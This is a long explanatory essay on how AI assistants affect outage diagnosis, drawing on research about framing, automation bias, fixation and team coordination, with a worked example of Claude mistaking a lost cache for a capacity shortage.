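The team's other example shows better what an agent can add. A week earlier, an alarm on another new model had looked like a capacity shortage across the whole model. The agent matched the errors to records of where the system had sent each request. Two cells, the team's term for isolated groups of servers, accounted for 96.5% of the errors. (Somarouthu adds that the remaining cells had none, so the other 3.5% presumably could not be matched to a cell.) The concentration of errors ruled out a general shortage and pointed to uneven quotas between cells. Checking the quotas then exposed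 a bug in a system that Kiro depends on. An engineer could have done the same matching, but doing it across dozens of cloud accounts on a weekend night would hardly have been practical.

Both stories come from the companies involved. Anthropic sells Claude, and the Kiro agent runs on the product that its team sells. The companies also chose which cases to tell, so the stories show what an assistant can do when it works well, but not how often it does so. Palcuie says outright that Claude does not fix Anthropic's incidents.

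### How a first explanation selects the evidence

The data-frame theory, which the psychologist Gary Klein introduced in 2006 with Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman, helps explain why a diagnosis of an ordinary bug would have ended the New Year's Eve investigation. A frame is an explanatory structure that accounts for the data a person already has and guides the search for more. People interpret data through a frame while adjusting the frame to fit the data, so responders never collect evidence without some explanation already in mind. A responder who thinks the image code has a bug would turn to the code, its release history and the team that owns it, and would have no reason to check a list of new accounts.

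The assistant can frame the problem wrongly. When Claude answers a prompt, its servers cache intermediate results so that they don't have to process the whole text again for each new word. If they lose this cache, they suddenly have to reprocess many prompts, and on Palcuie's graphs requests roughly double at the moment the errors appear. Every time, Claude interprets this as growth in traffic and recommends more servers. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times. A note in its instructions fixes this one pattern, but Claude still mistakes coincidence for cause in others. Engineers who have seen the failure before think of the cache, while newcomers, according to Palcuie, immediately accept that the problem is capacity.

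The graph fits both frames, but a responder who sees a "capacity problem" would check server counts, while one who sees a "lost cache" would check the cache and whatever emptied it. A frame also tends to suggest a remedy. Andy Matuschak's notes on *Klein et al.*, a 2007 chapter about the theory, list finding levers for action among eight functions of sensemaking. Counting the requests that customers actually sent should distinguish the two explanations, but a responder who has accepted the capacity frame has no reason to run that query.

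An assistant's brief gives the responder a frame for the problem and the data that the assistant selected using that frame. This helps when the frame is good, or when the brief shows which rival explanations the assistant tested and how. When the frame is wrong, the brief can mislead even a careful reader, because every item in it may be accurate while the evidence against the frame is in the telemetry that the assistant left out.

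In a question-and-answer session that Salter (2026) wrote up in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, Allspaw asked what an AI tool dismisses as unimportant when it sifts through data. Every timeline, including an assistant's, reflects its author's opinion of which events matter. Allspaw's colleague Beth Adele Long added that responders can judge a coworker's short remark from years of knowing that person. Checking a long block of text from an assistant during an incident takes much more effort.

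People may also read an omission as good news. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians from nine US states on the causes of acute respiratory failure. Each clinician judged three cases alone and six with AI predictions. One group saw every prediction, while the system withheld from the other group the predictions it was likely to get wrong. Withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, where clinicians missed a condition that was present. The most likely explanation is that clinicians still took a missing prediction to mean the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it meant they should make their own assessment.

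A responder can ask the assistant which queries failed, which systems it could not reach, what it checked and found normal, and what else would explain the same data. The answers will not be complete, because an assistant may have no sign that anything is missing, as when ARGUS investigated the deleted program image.

### Reading the brief first, or thinking first

If a brief frames the problem, it might be safer for responders to form their own view before reading it. No experiment has tested this with outage responders. The closest evidence, from puzzles, mock trials and medicine, supports forming a view first less strongly than one might expect.

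In the first minutes of an outage, "we don't know yet" is often the correct assessment, but a confident AI brief makes it harder to hold on to. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using obscure questions about films that the AI almost always got wrong. In the first, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76. When the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as a brief on a ticket does, the share of "don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%. Paying people for right answers and fining them for wrong ones raised that share only to 7%. The experiments deliberately used questions the AI would get wrong,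 and answering film trivia is different from diagnosing an outage.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) varied whether people saw an AI's assessment before or after making their own judgment. In the study, 150 people judged three fictional defendants from witness statements. Half judged each case before seeing a supposed AI assessment, and half afterwards. The assessment was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. When it was wrong, 66% of those who judged first were correct, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. When it was right, 35% of those who judged first got both cases right, compared with 63% of those who had already seen it.

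When the people who judged first then saw the wrong advice, their accuracy fell to 43%, against 34% in the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Committing to a view improved their first judgement but mostly did not protect their final one. A responder who thinks first and then simply adopts the brief therefore gains very little. The earlier view is useful only if the responder investigates when it disagrees with the brief.

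Experts may have the opposite problem. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Those who saw the AI's results along with the image agreed with 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who made a provisional diagnosis first. The latter group revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements after seeing the AI's results, or 5% of those where they and the AI had differed. The two groups were about equally accurate, at 91% and 90%. The AI alone reached 94%, so the radiologists' independence did not always help them.

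*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports the reverse. Physicians who diagnosed first moved strongly toward the AI's view once they saw its evidence. But the comparison included only 11 physicians, and all the trainees were in the group that saw everything at once. Whether people keep or drop a first judgement probably depends on their expertise and on how persuasive the advice looks.

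#### What thinking first costs in time

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave people logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time. The second experiment had 316 participants, half of whom worked against visible timers. Under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation at once took 41 seconds per puzzle, and people who answered before seeing it took 55. The faster group copied 59% of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations, and the slower group copied 44%. Their accuracy was still similar (74% and 76%), because following the AI also helped when it was right.

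The effect varied between participants. Among those who tended to over-rely on the AI, answering before seeing its advice raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%. The rest did about equally well in either order and were usually faster when they saw the advice first. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests reserving the extra seconds for difficult cases and for people who know they defer too easily.

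A clinical trial gives a more realistic estimate of how much time it takes to think before consulting the AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after working out a case. Scores averaged 85% with the AI first and 82% with the doctor first, which was not a significant difference. Doctors without AI averaged 75%. Cases took 631 seconds with the AI first and 688 with the doctor first, or 723 after excluding participants who departed from the procedure. Thinking first therefore added between one and one and a half minutes to a task of about ten. The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on final diagnoses and next steps, the decisions closest to a responder's.

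*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that designs that force people to reason reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations of the AI's advice did. But people tended to like and trust a design less if it helped them perform better, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy demanding thought.

#### Keeping the assistant's view independent

The order also affects the assistant. Everett and colleagues instructed their model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but its second opinion still partly repeated the doctor's. In a sample of cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% when it had not.

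In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how seeing an expert's reasoning affects a model's accuracy, using 61 published medical cases and 21 configurations of eight models. When the reasoning included the right diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, partly because they repeated it. When the reasoning left it out, they listed it 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o lost almost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting lost nothing. Newer models may resist the effect better, but a responder can't tell during an outage whether theirs does. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered the lost accuracy in the three models they tried this on.

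#### A rule for the first minutes

The assistant should start as soon as the alert goes off, using the raw alert and the three requests for evidence, without anyone's theory. While the assistant works, or before opening a brief already on the ticket, the responder spends at most two minutes on the alert and the main graphs. Before reading the brief, the responder writes one sentence giving the most likely explanation, or "I don't know yet", and one observation that would count against it. If the brief gives a different explanation, the next query should be one whose result would show which is more likely. If the explanations match, it is still worth looking at the raw data once, because the same graph may have misled both the responder and the assistant.

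For a familiar alert, or when damage is growing by the minute and the proposed step is easy to undo, the responder should read the brief first. The experiments give no reason to expect this to reduce accuracy much, and saving time matters more in an outage. The two-minute limit is a judgement based on the delays in the clinical trial, and nobody has tested the rule on live incidents. Tools that post their findings straight into the incident channel would also need a small change, so that they show a brief is ready but hide its contents until someone opens it.

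## Testing explanations and abandoning a wrong one

A few minutes into an outage, the responders usually have a leading explanation, suggested by the assistant's brief or by one of them. It can be wrong even if it was reasonable given what they knew at the time. According to *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), fixation starts with a first assessment that fits the partial evidence available early on. The incident then develops in an unexpected direction, and people miss the new evidence or explain it away.

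Sticking with a wrong explanation counts as fixation only if it lasts for some time and the people involved are able to understand the evidence they overlook. A responder who can't interpret the error "address already in use" because they don't know that a machine can run out of ports lacks knowledge and isn't fixated.

### How fixation looks in an incident channel

In 1990, Woods and the psychologist Véronique De Keyser described three patterns of fixation. Each would show up differently in the responders' chat channel.

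In the pattern called "everything but that", people go through many hypotheses without ever considering the right one. They look incoherent to an observer because they jump from one action to the next and nothing works. In the incident channel, engineers might blame a bad release, a slow database or a cloud provider, dropping each explanation when somebody thinks of another. An AI assistant that offers five possible causes can prolong this if the true one isn't among them.

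The pattern called "this and nothing else" is easier to spot. People hold on to one idea, repeat the same action and recheck the same data. Woods and colleagues note that people doing this often see that nothing is improving and carry on anyway. In the incident channel, someone restarts the same service for the third time, or posts the same graph again with a slightly different time range.

In the "everything is O.K." pattern, people don't react to a change despite several signs of it. Somebody writes that the alert is always noisy, or that the provider's console is green, and the team moves on. This may be the hardest pattern to catch, because people may write almost nothing in the channel. An assistant makes it worse if it reports no anomalies without mentioning the systems it couldn't reach.

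Responders can't investigate every discrepancy, or they would never form a coherent picture of the outage. Some faults are harder to diagnose because strong early cues suggest a plausible wrong answer, while the cues for the right answer come later and are usually weaker. Psychologists call these garden-path problems. People get them wrong by using reasoning that works most of the time.

People who read the channel afterwards will be too quick to conclude that the responders fixated on one explanation. Woods and Cook's *Perspectives on Human Error* describes a study in which anaesthetists rated care as substandard when the patient had come to harm, but accepted identical care when the outcome was neutral. Warning people about this bias doesn't remove it. Reviewers would be fairer if they asked which cues the responders could see at the time, and how many similar cues had turned out to mean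 nothing.

### Thirty-nine trainees and a blocked tube

Jenny Rudolph, who studies how doctors handle crises, compared 39 anaesthesia trainees as they dealt with the same staged emergency. *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2007) describes the case. The trainee takes over the anaesthetic for a 29-year-old woman, played by a computer-controlled mannequin, who urgently needs her appendix out. The ventilator is not getting enough air into her lungs. Several diagnoses seem plausible, but only a breathing tube partly blocked by mucus is consistent with all the evidence. Treating anything else brings no lasting improvement. Meanwhile her blood oxygen slowly falls, and her heart may eventually stop.

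Some trainees stalled because they couldn't form a diagnosis from the signs they studied. They didn't treat or test anything, so they learned nothing new. Others fixated on a plausible diagnosis they had quickly reached. They briefly considered one or two alternatives but returned to the first diagnosis each time, and most kept repeating a single treatment. They noticed the patient's responses but interpreted them as further support for what they already believed.

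Another group of trainees thought of a wide range of diagnoses but still failed. They carried out at most one treatment or test for each diagnosis before moving on, so they never had enough evidence to choose. Rudolph called this diagnostic vagabonding. The adaptive trainees, who solved the problem, worked through the standard steps for a diagnosis in order. When the steps failed, they dropped that diagnosis and used what they had learned to choose the next one.

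Earlier research mostly recommended considering more alternatives to cure fixation, but the wandering trainees show that this can replace fixation with another failure. *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving*, a 2009 paper on the same data, argues that confirmation bias can help. That makes sense if people need some attachment to a diagnosis to finish testing it.

Morrison and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how acting, interpreting and thinking of new diagnoses affect one another. In the model, a poor process can gain so much momentum that the other activities can no longer correct it. The simulation is built largely on one staged case, and the four groups come from Rudolph's own classification of what the trainees said and did. Responders can't use either to work out how many minutes they have left to change course.

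Treating a symptom can also expose a cause that nobody has thought of. In an operation that Woods and colleagues describe, a patient's blood pressure fell because a drug that lowers it was flowing in by mistake. The team couldn't find the cause but gave the right drugs to raise the pressure. They noticed the bags of fluid already on the stand only when they went to hang another.

An assistant can produce ten explanations in seconds, which would help a responder who has stalled but distract one who is wandering from one explanation to another. The wandering responder would do better to have the assistant finish checking one explanation before anyone proposes another.

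### What four chat logs recorded

Grayson used the chat logs of four software incidents to plot on a timeline when responders raised and abandoned hypotheses. The chart linked each hypothesis to the signals that had prompted it and the interventions made during the incident. A "line of certainty" across the chart separated tentative ideas from those that people acted on.

Hypotheses were hard to test in these incidents because one problem could mask another, separate problems could overlap, and some measurements were too limited to help. Monitoring could also fail along with the system, as in the Apache case, and engineers take longer to abandon a wrong explanation when the monitoring that would refute it is down.

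Grayson suggested a "reorientation" role for a team member, or a tool that tracks the hypotheses in the channel and encourages a broader search. Grayson also suggested showing contrasting sources of data on the same thing, and left both ideas for later research to test. A language model could now do much of the reading for the tracking tool, but it would have access only to what people type. If a responder sticks to an idea without saying so, the chat has no record of it, which also limits what Grayson's charts can show about fixation.

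### Technicians who only fed the machine data

In 1985, Woods criticised how the expert systems of the 1980s divided work between person and machine. His *Cognitive Technologies* describes a typical session in which the machine selects the information to collect, the person collects it, and the machine produces a solution for the person to accept or reject. The person is responsible for the result but has had little part in reaching it. Woods asked how people in that position would recognise a wrong solution, and whether a machine offering its own answer would widen the search or make fixation worse.

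Two years later, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, observed technicians as they used an expert system to find faults in an electromechanical device. The technicians were only supposed to carry out the checks and measurements the system requested and enter the results. But the instructions left out details, the equipment was sometimes in a condition the designers hadn't foreseen, and some faults were outside the system's knowledge base. Mistakes also led its diagnosis astray, and it needed help to recover.

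The technicians who did well formed their own ideas about the fault, judged whether the system's next request made sense, and filled in what the instructions left out. When the system went off track, they noticed and redirected it. Those who only gave it data kept following it, spent longer on unproductive lines of investigation, and reached dead ends more often.

Knowledge and activity are hard to separate here, because a technician who understands the device can more easily object to a bad request. So telling a novice to be more active may achieve little. The old system was also much more rigid than a language model, which accepts corrections in ordinary words.

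But the same division of labour can return during an outage. An assistant that lacks access to a machine may ask the responder to run a command there and paste in the output. After five requests, the responder may have stopped thinking about the fault. As a simple safeguard, the responder can ask the assistant before running each command which explanations the result could rule out. If the assistant has no good answer, the responder should choose the next check.

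### Pilots with a poor route on the screen

People can work hard at a problem and still accept a computer's bad suggestion. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to choose new routes for four flights that had run into bad weather. Ten pilots sketched their own routes while the computer calculated fuel and timing. Another ten could also ask it for a route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools and saw a suggested route as soon as each case opened.

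The third flight was from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Thunderstorms lay across the route, some reaching 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. With its default settings, the computer treated the forecast as certain and proposed going east, between two severe storms that might grow and merge. One pilot in the sketching group chose that route, compared with three of those who could ask for a suggestion and four of those who got one automatically.

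*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same experiment, says that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The counts were four pilots and one, in groups of ten, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about three times in ten.

The pilots' reasoning, which they spoke aloud as they worked, is better evidence than the count. Nine of the ten who got the automatic suggestion worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five and three in the other groups, so they were not accepting the computer's answer blindly. But several produced a western route and rejected it only because moderate turbulence was forecast at some altitudes over its last third. They then took the eastern route by default, without considering how uncertain the forecast around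 it was. One said afterwards that the western route would have been better.

Leaving people without suggestions also caused problems. The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route had picked it one waypoint at a time, and another went so far round the storms that the route used 24% more fuel than a reasonable western one. On the second flight, where the computer's suggestion was good, four of the sketching pilots chose a slower route, and three pilots in that group had never looked at the winds. Only one of the 20 pilots with computer help chose the slower route.

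In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) report on 27 flight dispatchers as well as the 30 pilots. They conclude that an early suggestion affects how people assess the situation as well as how they compare solutions. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang et al. (2024) see a similar problem in newer AI systems, many of which give a finished recommendation and ignore the rest of the person's decision process.

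In an outage, the equivalent mistake is to reject a rival explanation because one fact doesn't fit it, then keep the assistant's explanation without looking for facts that don't fit that. Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer should show the best route of each kind, such as one north and one south of a storm, so that the user has to compare them. A responder can similarly ask the assistant for the best case for each explanation, and for an observation that would distinguish between them. Layton and colleagues also warn that people may fixate on the options the computer offers, so the list of explanations should still include "something else".

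### Why a lost cache looks like a capacity shortage

In March 2026, Palcuie described an error in which Claude mistakes a lost cache for a capacity shortage. This could be a garden-path problem. Servers that lose their cache have to repeat the prefill, the first pass over a whole prompt, which fills the cache, so their workload jumps even if customer traffic hasn't increased.

The published transcript labels the line that doubles on Palcuie's graph "filter requests", presumably a mishearing of "prefill requests". If so, the line counts work inside the system, but anyone who sees the word "requests" is likely to think of requests from customers. In most web services, a surge in requests followed by errors would suggest too few servers. Here too the servers have more work than they can handle, so "capacity problem" fairly describes the symptom, but it doesn't explain why the work increased.

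Some invented figures make it easy to work out how much the answer "capacity" should influence a responder who knows about Claude's habit of giving it. Suppose a team has had 400 incidents with a graph of this shape, 300 caused by a lost cache and 100 by a real shortage of capacity. Before anyone asks the assistant, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of the cache.

Suppose also that the assistant answers "capacity" in 90% of capacity faults and 80% of cache faults. The responder then checks the cache-hit rate, the share of requests answered from saved results. This rate drops in 95% of cache faults and 10% of capacity faults.

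| Evidence so far | Cache faults | Capacity faults | Odds for a lost cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| The graph alone | 300 | 100 | 3 to 1 |
| The assistant answers "capacity" | 240 | 90 | about 2.7 to 1 |
| The cache-hit rate has dropped too | 228 | 9 | about 25 to 1 |

The assistant's usual answer hardly changes the odds, because it gives that answer almost as often when the cache is at fault. The hit-rate query changes the odds far more, whatever its result. If the hit rate has not dropped, 12 cache faults and 81 capacity faults remain, so the odds are almost 7 to 1 in favour of capacity. An answer of "cache loss" from the assistant would also be more informative than its usual one. Assuming it has only two possible answers, it says "cache loss" in 60 of the cache faults and 10 of the capacity faults, so the odds become 6 to 1 in favour of a cache fault.

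A responder who doesn't know about the habit would draw the opposite conclusion. If they believe the assistant says "capacity" in only 10% of cache faults, its answer shifts their odds from 3 to 1 in favor of a cache fault to 3 to 1 in favor of a capacity problem.

Woods, drawing on mathematical models of a person working with an automatic monitor, argued in 1985 that the person should treat the machine's output as evidence to weigh with other evidence. That output quickly loses value as evidence if the machine is biased towards one answer, even if it is good at detecting faults.

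Few teams will have percentages like these. The calculation also assumes that there are only two possible causes and that the hit rate is the same whatever the assistant answers. But a responder can apply the reasoning without numbers by asking of each piece of evidence, "Would I expect to see this if the other explanation were true?" If so, the responder needs a different query to tell the two explanations apart.

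### Ways out of a wrong explanation

Asking what would disprove the leading idea takes little effort and suits a team stuck on "this and nothing else". The responders should write down the result they expect before they run the query, since the fixated trainees read almost any response as support. At Anthropic, the entry might be "if this is a capacity problem, the cache-hit rate should be normal". An assistant can suggest and run such tests. The method is less useful for a team stuck in "everything but that", because disproving one wrong idea after another doesn't supply the right one.

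According to Woods and colleagues, data on how people revised mistaken assessments show that breaking a fixation usually takes someone with a fresh point of view. Of the remedies considered here, bringing in a newcomer has the most direct support. But a newcomer who is told "we have a capacity problem, can you take a look?" has already lost much of that fresh view. A better briefing gives the symptoms, the times and everything the team has changed, since those changes may have caused some of the symptoms. It leaves out the team's theory until the newcomer has looked at the data.

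A new session of the assistant can do the same kind of check without waking anyone. It should start from the raw alert and the list of changes rather than the old conversation, which contains the theory the team wants to test.

Assigned dissent means giving one person, or an assistant, the job of arguing against the leading explanation. Woods and colleagues list it among techniques that could reduce fixation in principle. A critic told to disagree will do so whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, so the odds example suggests that the team should treat only the critic's findings as evidence, not the disagreement itself. Each objection should therefore come with a query that could settle it. The team should finish one query before it takes up the next objection, because otherwise it may stop fixating on one explanation only to drift between several.

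When a misreading recurs, the best remedy may be a better graph, because poor feedback about a system's state often contributes to fixation. If a graph showed customer requests and prefill requests as two labelled lines, a lost cache would appear as one line rising without the other, and both the assistant and the newest engineer could see it.

Teams also need a signal for when to use these remedies, because people who are fixated don't feel fixated. A reasonable signal is the second time the same action fails, or the first time a written prediction turns out wrong. These thresholds are a judgement based on the patterns above, and a team whose service is deteriorating quickly may want to ask for a fresh view sooner.

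### Whether copies of one model count as separate views

Matching answers from four sessions with the same assistant may be little better evidence than one answer. Woods distinguished redundant arrangements, in which a second party solves the same problem again, from diverse ones. A redundant session can catch an accidental slip, such as a query with the wrong time range, but it can't be relied on to catch an error that comes from the model's training or from a gap in the telemetry, because all the sessions share both.

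The cache error appears to be shared in this way, since Claude repeated it however often Palcuie asked. If every copy that sees the same graph in the worked example gives the same answer, a second "capacity" adds no evidence, and the odds stay at about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the cache. Given the same two answers, a responder who trusts the assistant too much and also counts the copies as independent goes from 3 to 1 in favour of capacity to 27 to 1.

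Starting a new session with the model still helps against errors that come from the conversation. A model that has seen a person's diagnosis tends to repeat it, as Everett and colleagues found with doctors, and a new session hasn't seen it. If two sessions with the same data name different causes, the data probably aren't enough to identify the cause, and the responder has reason to distrust a confident answer from either.

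A model from another company should be more independent, though perhaps less than a team would hope. Lu and colleagues found that the mix of errors depended more on the software around a model than on the model itself, so two models in the same product may overlook the same things. Giving the sessions different evidence could help more. One might get only the data on what customers sent, and another only the servers' measurements. If both identify the same cause, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two sessions that read the same graph. A team can check how much its sessions' errors overlap by replaying past incidents and counting how often the second session is wrong when the first is.

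## Keeping responders and assistants informed of each other's work

A test that rules out an explanation helps a team only if the other responders hear about it. Laura Maguire, who studied outage response at Ohio State University, opens the ACM Queue article *Managing the Hidden Costs of Coordination* (2019) with a case in which users of an online service began reporting 502 errors at 9:22 one morning. These errors mean that one server got an invalid response from another. At 9:23, five responders were checking logs and dashboards. In less than seven minutes they had proposed eight explanations and discarded five. Within ten minutes, ten people were responding and had opened tickets with three other services. An engineer who joined in the eighth minute would have needed to know which three explanations remained, who was testing them, and why the team had dropped the others.

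### Common ground and how teams lose it

Two pianists playing a duet have to play the same piece, which Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call coordination of content. They also have to come in together and match each other's tempo, which is coordination of process. Clark and Brennan argue that people can't begin to coordinate content without a large amount of common ground. Klein, Feltovich, David Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extended Clark's work on conversation to relay races, road traffic and football coaching.

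In their account, people who work together have a usually unspoken agreement called the Basic Compact. Each person puts up with some inconvenience for the sake of the joint work, helps to repair misunderstandings, and tells the others before dropping out. Suppose Bob doesn't know the way home from a party and follows Alice's car. If Alice has agreed to lead, she drives more slowly and avoids complicated shortcuts. If Bob only heard from a friend that she would lead, he may see her turn down several side streets, decide that she is lost, and drive off while she circles back to look for him.

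Responders also have to be able to predict what their colleagues will do and redirect them. A responder who knows that a colleague needs two more minutes to check the database can plan around that. If someone else finds the fault in the meantime, the colleague has to be willing to stop.

Common ground makes this possible. It includes what people knew beforehand, what has happened since they started, and what they can see of the present situation. Klein and colleagues say it needs constant repair, because people have access to different data and interpret the same events differently. A team therefore has to keep updating it and can't just write everything down once.

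Researchers have repeatedly found one kind of breakdown, in which one person wrongly assumes that another knows something. The other person doesn't realise there is anything to ask about, and the first takes the silence as confirmation. In one flight simulation, researchers gave an airline crew a fuel leak in one wing. The captain suspected a faulty gauge but realised that a real leak would unbalance the aircraft, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether there was any trouble. The first officer said no, although the plane was handling badly. The first officer was managing to keep it level and assumed that the others already knew about the leak. The crew needed another ten minutes to establish that the plane was losing fuel.

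Clark described four steps in receiving a message: noticing it, reading it, understanding it and acting on it. If a colleague acts sensibly on a message, the sender can infer that the earlier steps succeeded, but sending it is no evidence that any of them did. During one army exercise, a critical event appeared on a large shared display, and the brigade commander phoned a staff member to make sure he had seen it. Responders can also miss an assistant's post in a busy incident channel.

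*Reconsidering Common Ground* reports difficulties in using Clark's theory to analyse a recorded abdominal operation. The theory seems more useful for working out what team members failed to tell one another than for measuring how well informed they are.

### How present-day assistants do as team members

The army exercise comes from *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004), which turns these requirements into a list for designers. Klein and his colleagues thought no automation foreseeable at the time could take a full part in the Basic Compact. Language models can now read and write ordinary messages, which meets some of the challenges but makes little difference to others.

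The compact requires an automated team member to tell the others when it is failing. An assistant can report a failed query, but it can't report a gap it doesn't detect, as with ARGUS and the deleted program image. It also gives no notice if it crashes during an investigation.

People readily hand tasks to simple machines because they can predict what the machines will do. Klein, Woods and colleagues warn that making an agent more adaptable can make it less predictable. The warning applies to language models, as the shifting confidence estimates in ARGUS showed. Limiting what an agent can do partly remedies this. Salter reports that Beth Adele Long favours read-only access during incidents, because incidents are confusing enough without responders having to undo a bizarre decision an AI carried out at high speed.

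Assistants have improved most in how easily people can redirect them. A responder can change the course of an investigation with one sentence, which technicians using the rigid expert system of the 1980s could not do. But the correction may not last, as Palcuie found with the lost cache.

Airline pilots often wondered what their flight management computer was doing, why, and what it would do next. An assistant that works silently for ten minutes and then posts a finished diagnosis leaves responders with the same questions. This should be one of the easier problems to fix, because the software around the model runs each query and could post a line about it.

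Assistants are worse than people at noticing how responders are doing, which people judge partly from pauses and changes of pace. In a chat channel, a responder who has gone quiet may be stuck, asleep or on the phone to the database team, and an assistant that reads only the channel can't tell which.

A good team member also warns others of trouble early enough for them to prepare. Aircraft automation can compensate for ice on a wing without the crew noticing. When the automation nears its limits, the pilots have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. Alarms set at fixed thresholds tend to go off too early or too late. A diagnostic assistant could instead report after several fruitless queries that it has no good lead, so that someone else can start looking before it gives up.

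### Listening in at mission control

NASA's controllers spent little effort updating one another, because they could listen to one another work. For *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control* (1999), Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods spent more than 130 hours observing controllers during parts of four missions and 27 simulations. Each controller typically listened to at least four voice loops, which are open audio channels, at once and could speak on one at a time. Everybody heard the flight director's loop, which carried only brief, important messages. Specialists worked out the details with their support staff on separate loops.

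During the hydraulic leak at the launch of STS-76, the controller for mechanical systems and a support specialist compared their estimates of the leak rate on their own loop and settled on 0.3% to 0.6% per minute. All the controllers knew the abort limit was 1%, so the report to the flight director could be short. The controller for the booster rockets waited for a pause to give routine news.

Many of the other controllers immediately started listening to the mechanical team's own loop. The team at first recommended cutting the mission from seven days to three, and the flight director soon asked every controller how this would affect their systems. Those who had been listening had more time to prepare an answer.

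Controllers also listened to a colleague's loop to judge how busy the colleague was before interrupting. Someone who got a call at a bad moment could answer "Standby". This left most of the effort of getting information to the people who wanted it, so those dealing with the fault could keep working.

Responders to software outages rarely have anything similar. They are usually in different places, and Woods and Allspaw note in their introduction to the same issue of ACM Queue that people connected by chat can't observe each other. Responders also can't read a channel while they are looking at graphs. An assistant can follow every channel at once, so it could alert a responder to news that affects their work. It could follow the controllers' division by posting its conclusion and what that means for the plan in the main channel, and putting the query results in a thread.

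Patterson and colleagues had no mission control without voice loops to compare against, so they couldn't measure how much the loops improved the response. The controllers had also trained together in realistic simulations, so they could be briefer with each other than engineers from different teams who first meet during an outage.

### What an extra responder costs

For her doctoral research, Maguire examined 62 incident responses at four organisations over three years, according to the announcement of her talk *The Secret Lives of SREs*. She found that bringing in one helper takes a surprising amount of work. Somebody has to notice that the team needs help, decide which skills are missing, find someone available who has them, reach that person, and wait. They also have to write a briefing, sort out permissions, and perhaps slow down their own work until the helper is ready. Hardly anyone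 notices this effort on a normal day, but it is hard to spare while a failure is spreading.

The helper then asks for an update, which interrupts everybody else. To avoid the interruptions, a few responders may move to a private channel, and the rest no longer know what those responders have found. Companies sometimes try to stop people from forming these side channels. Maguire considers that a mistake, since people create them when the official channel takes too much effort to work in. She recommends passing the results back to the main group.

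Appointing an incident commander doesn't eliminate the problem of keeping everyone informed, because the commander can't easily coordinate people and follow the technical details at once. When events speed up, everyone may end up waiting for the commander.

Short public announcements take less effort. The slides for Maguire's *Adaptive Choreography & other tales of the secret lives of SREs* (2020) include "I'm checking the logs" and "I'm going to kill the jobs". Each takes a few seconds to type, and a colleague who knows why the jobs must keep running can object before they are killed.

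Software tools tend to leave the work of coordination to people. A colleague can see that someone is overloaded and adapt, but engineers have to configure a tool, maintain it and tolerate its irrelevant alerts. Chat programs make it easy to form a new group, but a latecomer has to scroll through a long list of messages to find the decisions that matter. Maguire described this before language models could summarise a channel, so it is probably her most dated finding. Her article identifies recurring patterns but doesn't measure how much time engineers lose to them.

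### Diagnosis without incident management

In *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management*, on the blog Surfing Complexity, Hochstein says that the AI products he knows of are designed for diagnosis and mitigation, and that none is designed to help a group of responders work together.

Hochstein first argues that any single investigator is limited. The owners of an overloaded database may see that the queries have changed, but only the team that sends the queries can explain why. A single investigator can also fixate on one explanation, and he is convinced that no individual AI agent will ever fully avoid this. One agent may be enough for some incidents, but a company has to recover from all of them, so it will eventually need several investigators, whether people or machines, and someone to coordinate them.

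An assistant can already summarise the situation for a responder who has just joined, but the responder has to ask, and the answer soon goes out of date. In Maguire's opening case, the team proposed eight explanations and discarded five in under seven minutes, or about one change every half minute. If the changes came evenly, a responder who read a perfect summary and then spent two minutes on a test would have missed about four of them.

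Hochstein thinks an AI incident manager would have to notice, without being asked, when a responder was struggling or had outdated information, and then decide how to help. To do that, it would need a model of what each responder believes. This is much harder than summarising a channel, because people don't type most of what they believe.

The prediction about fixation may be wrong, but even an agent that never fixated would have to tell people what it was doing and learn things from them that the telemetry doesn't contain.

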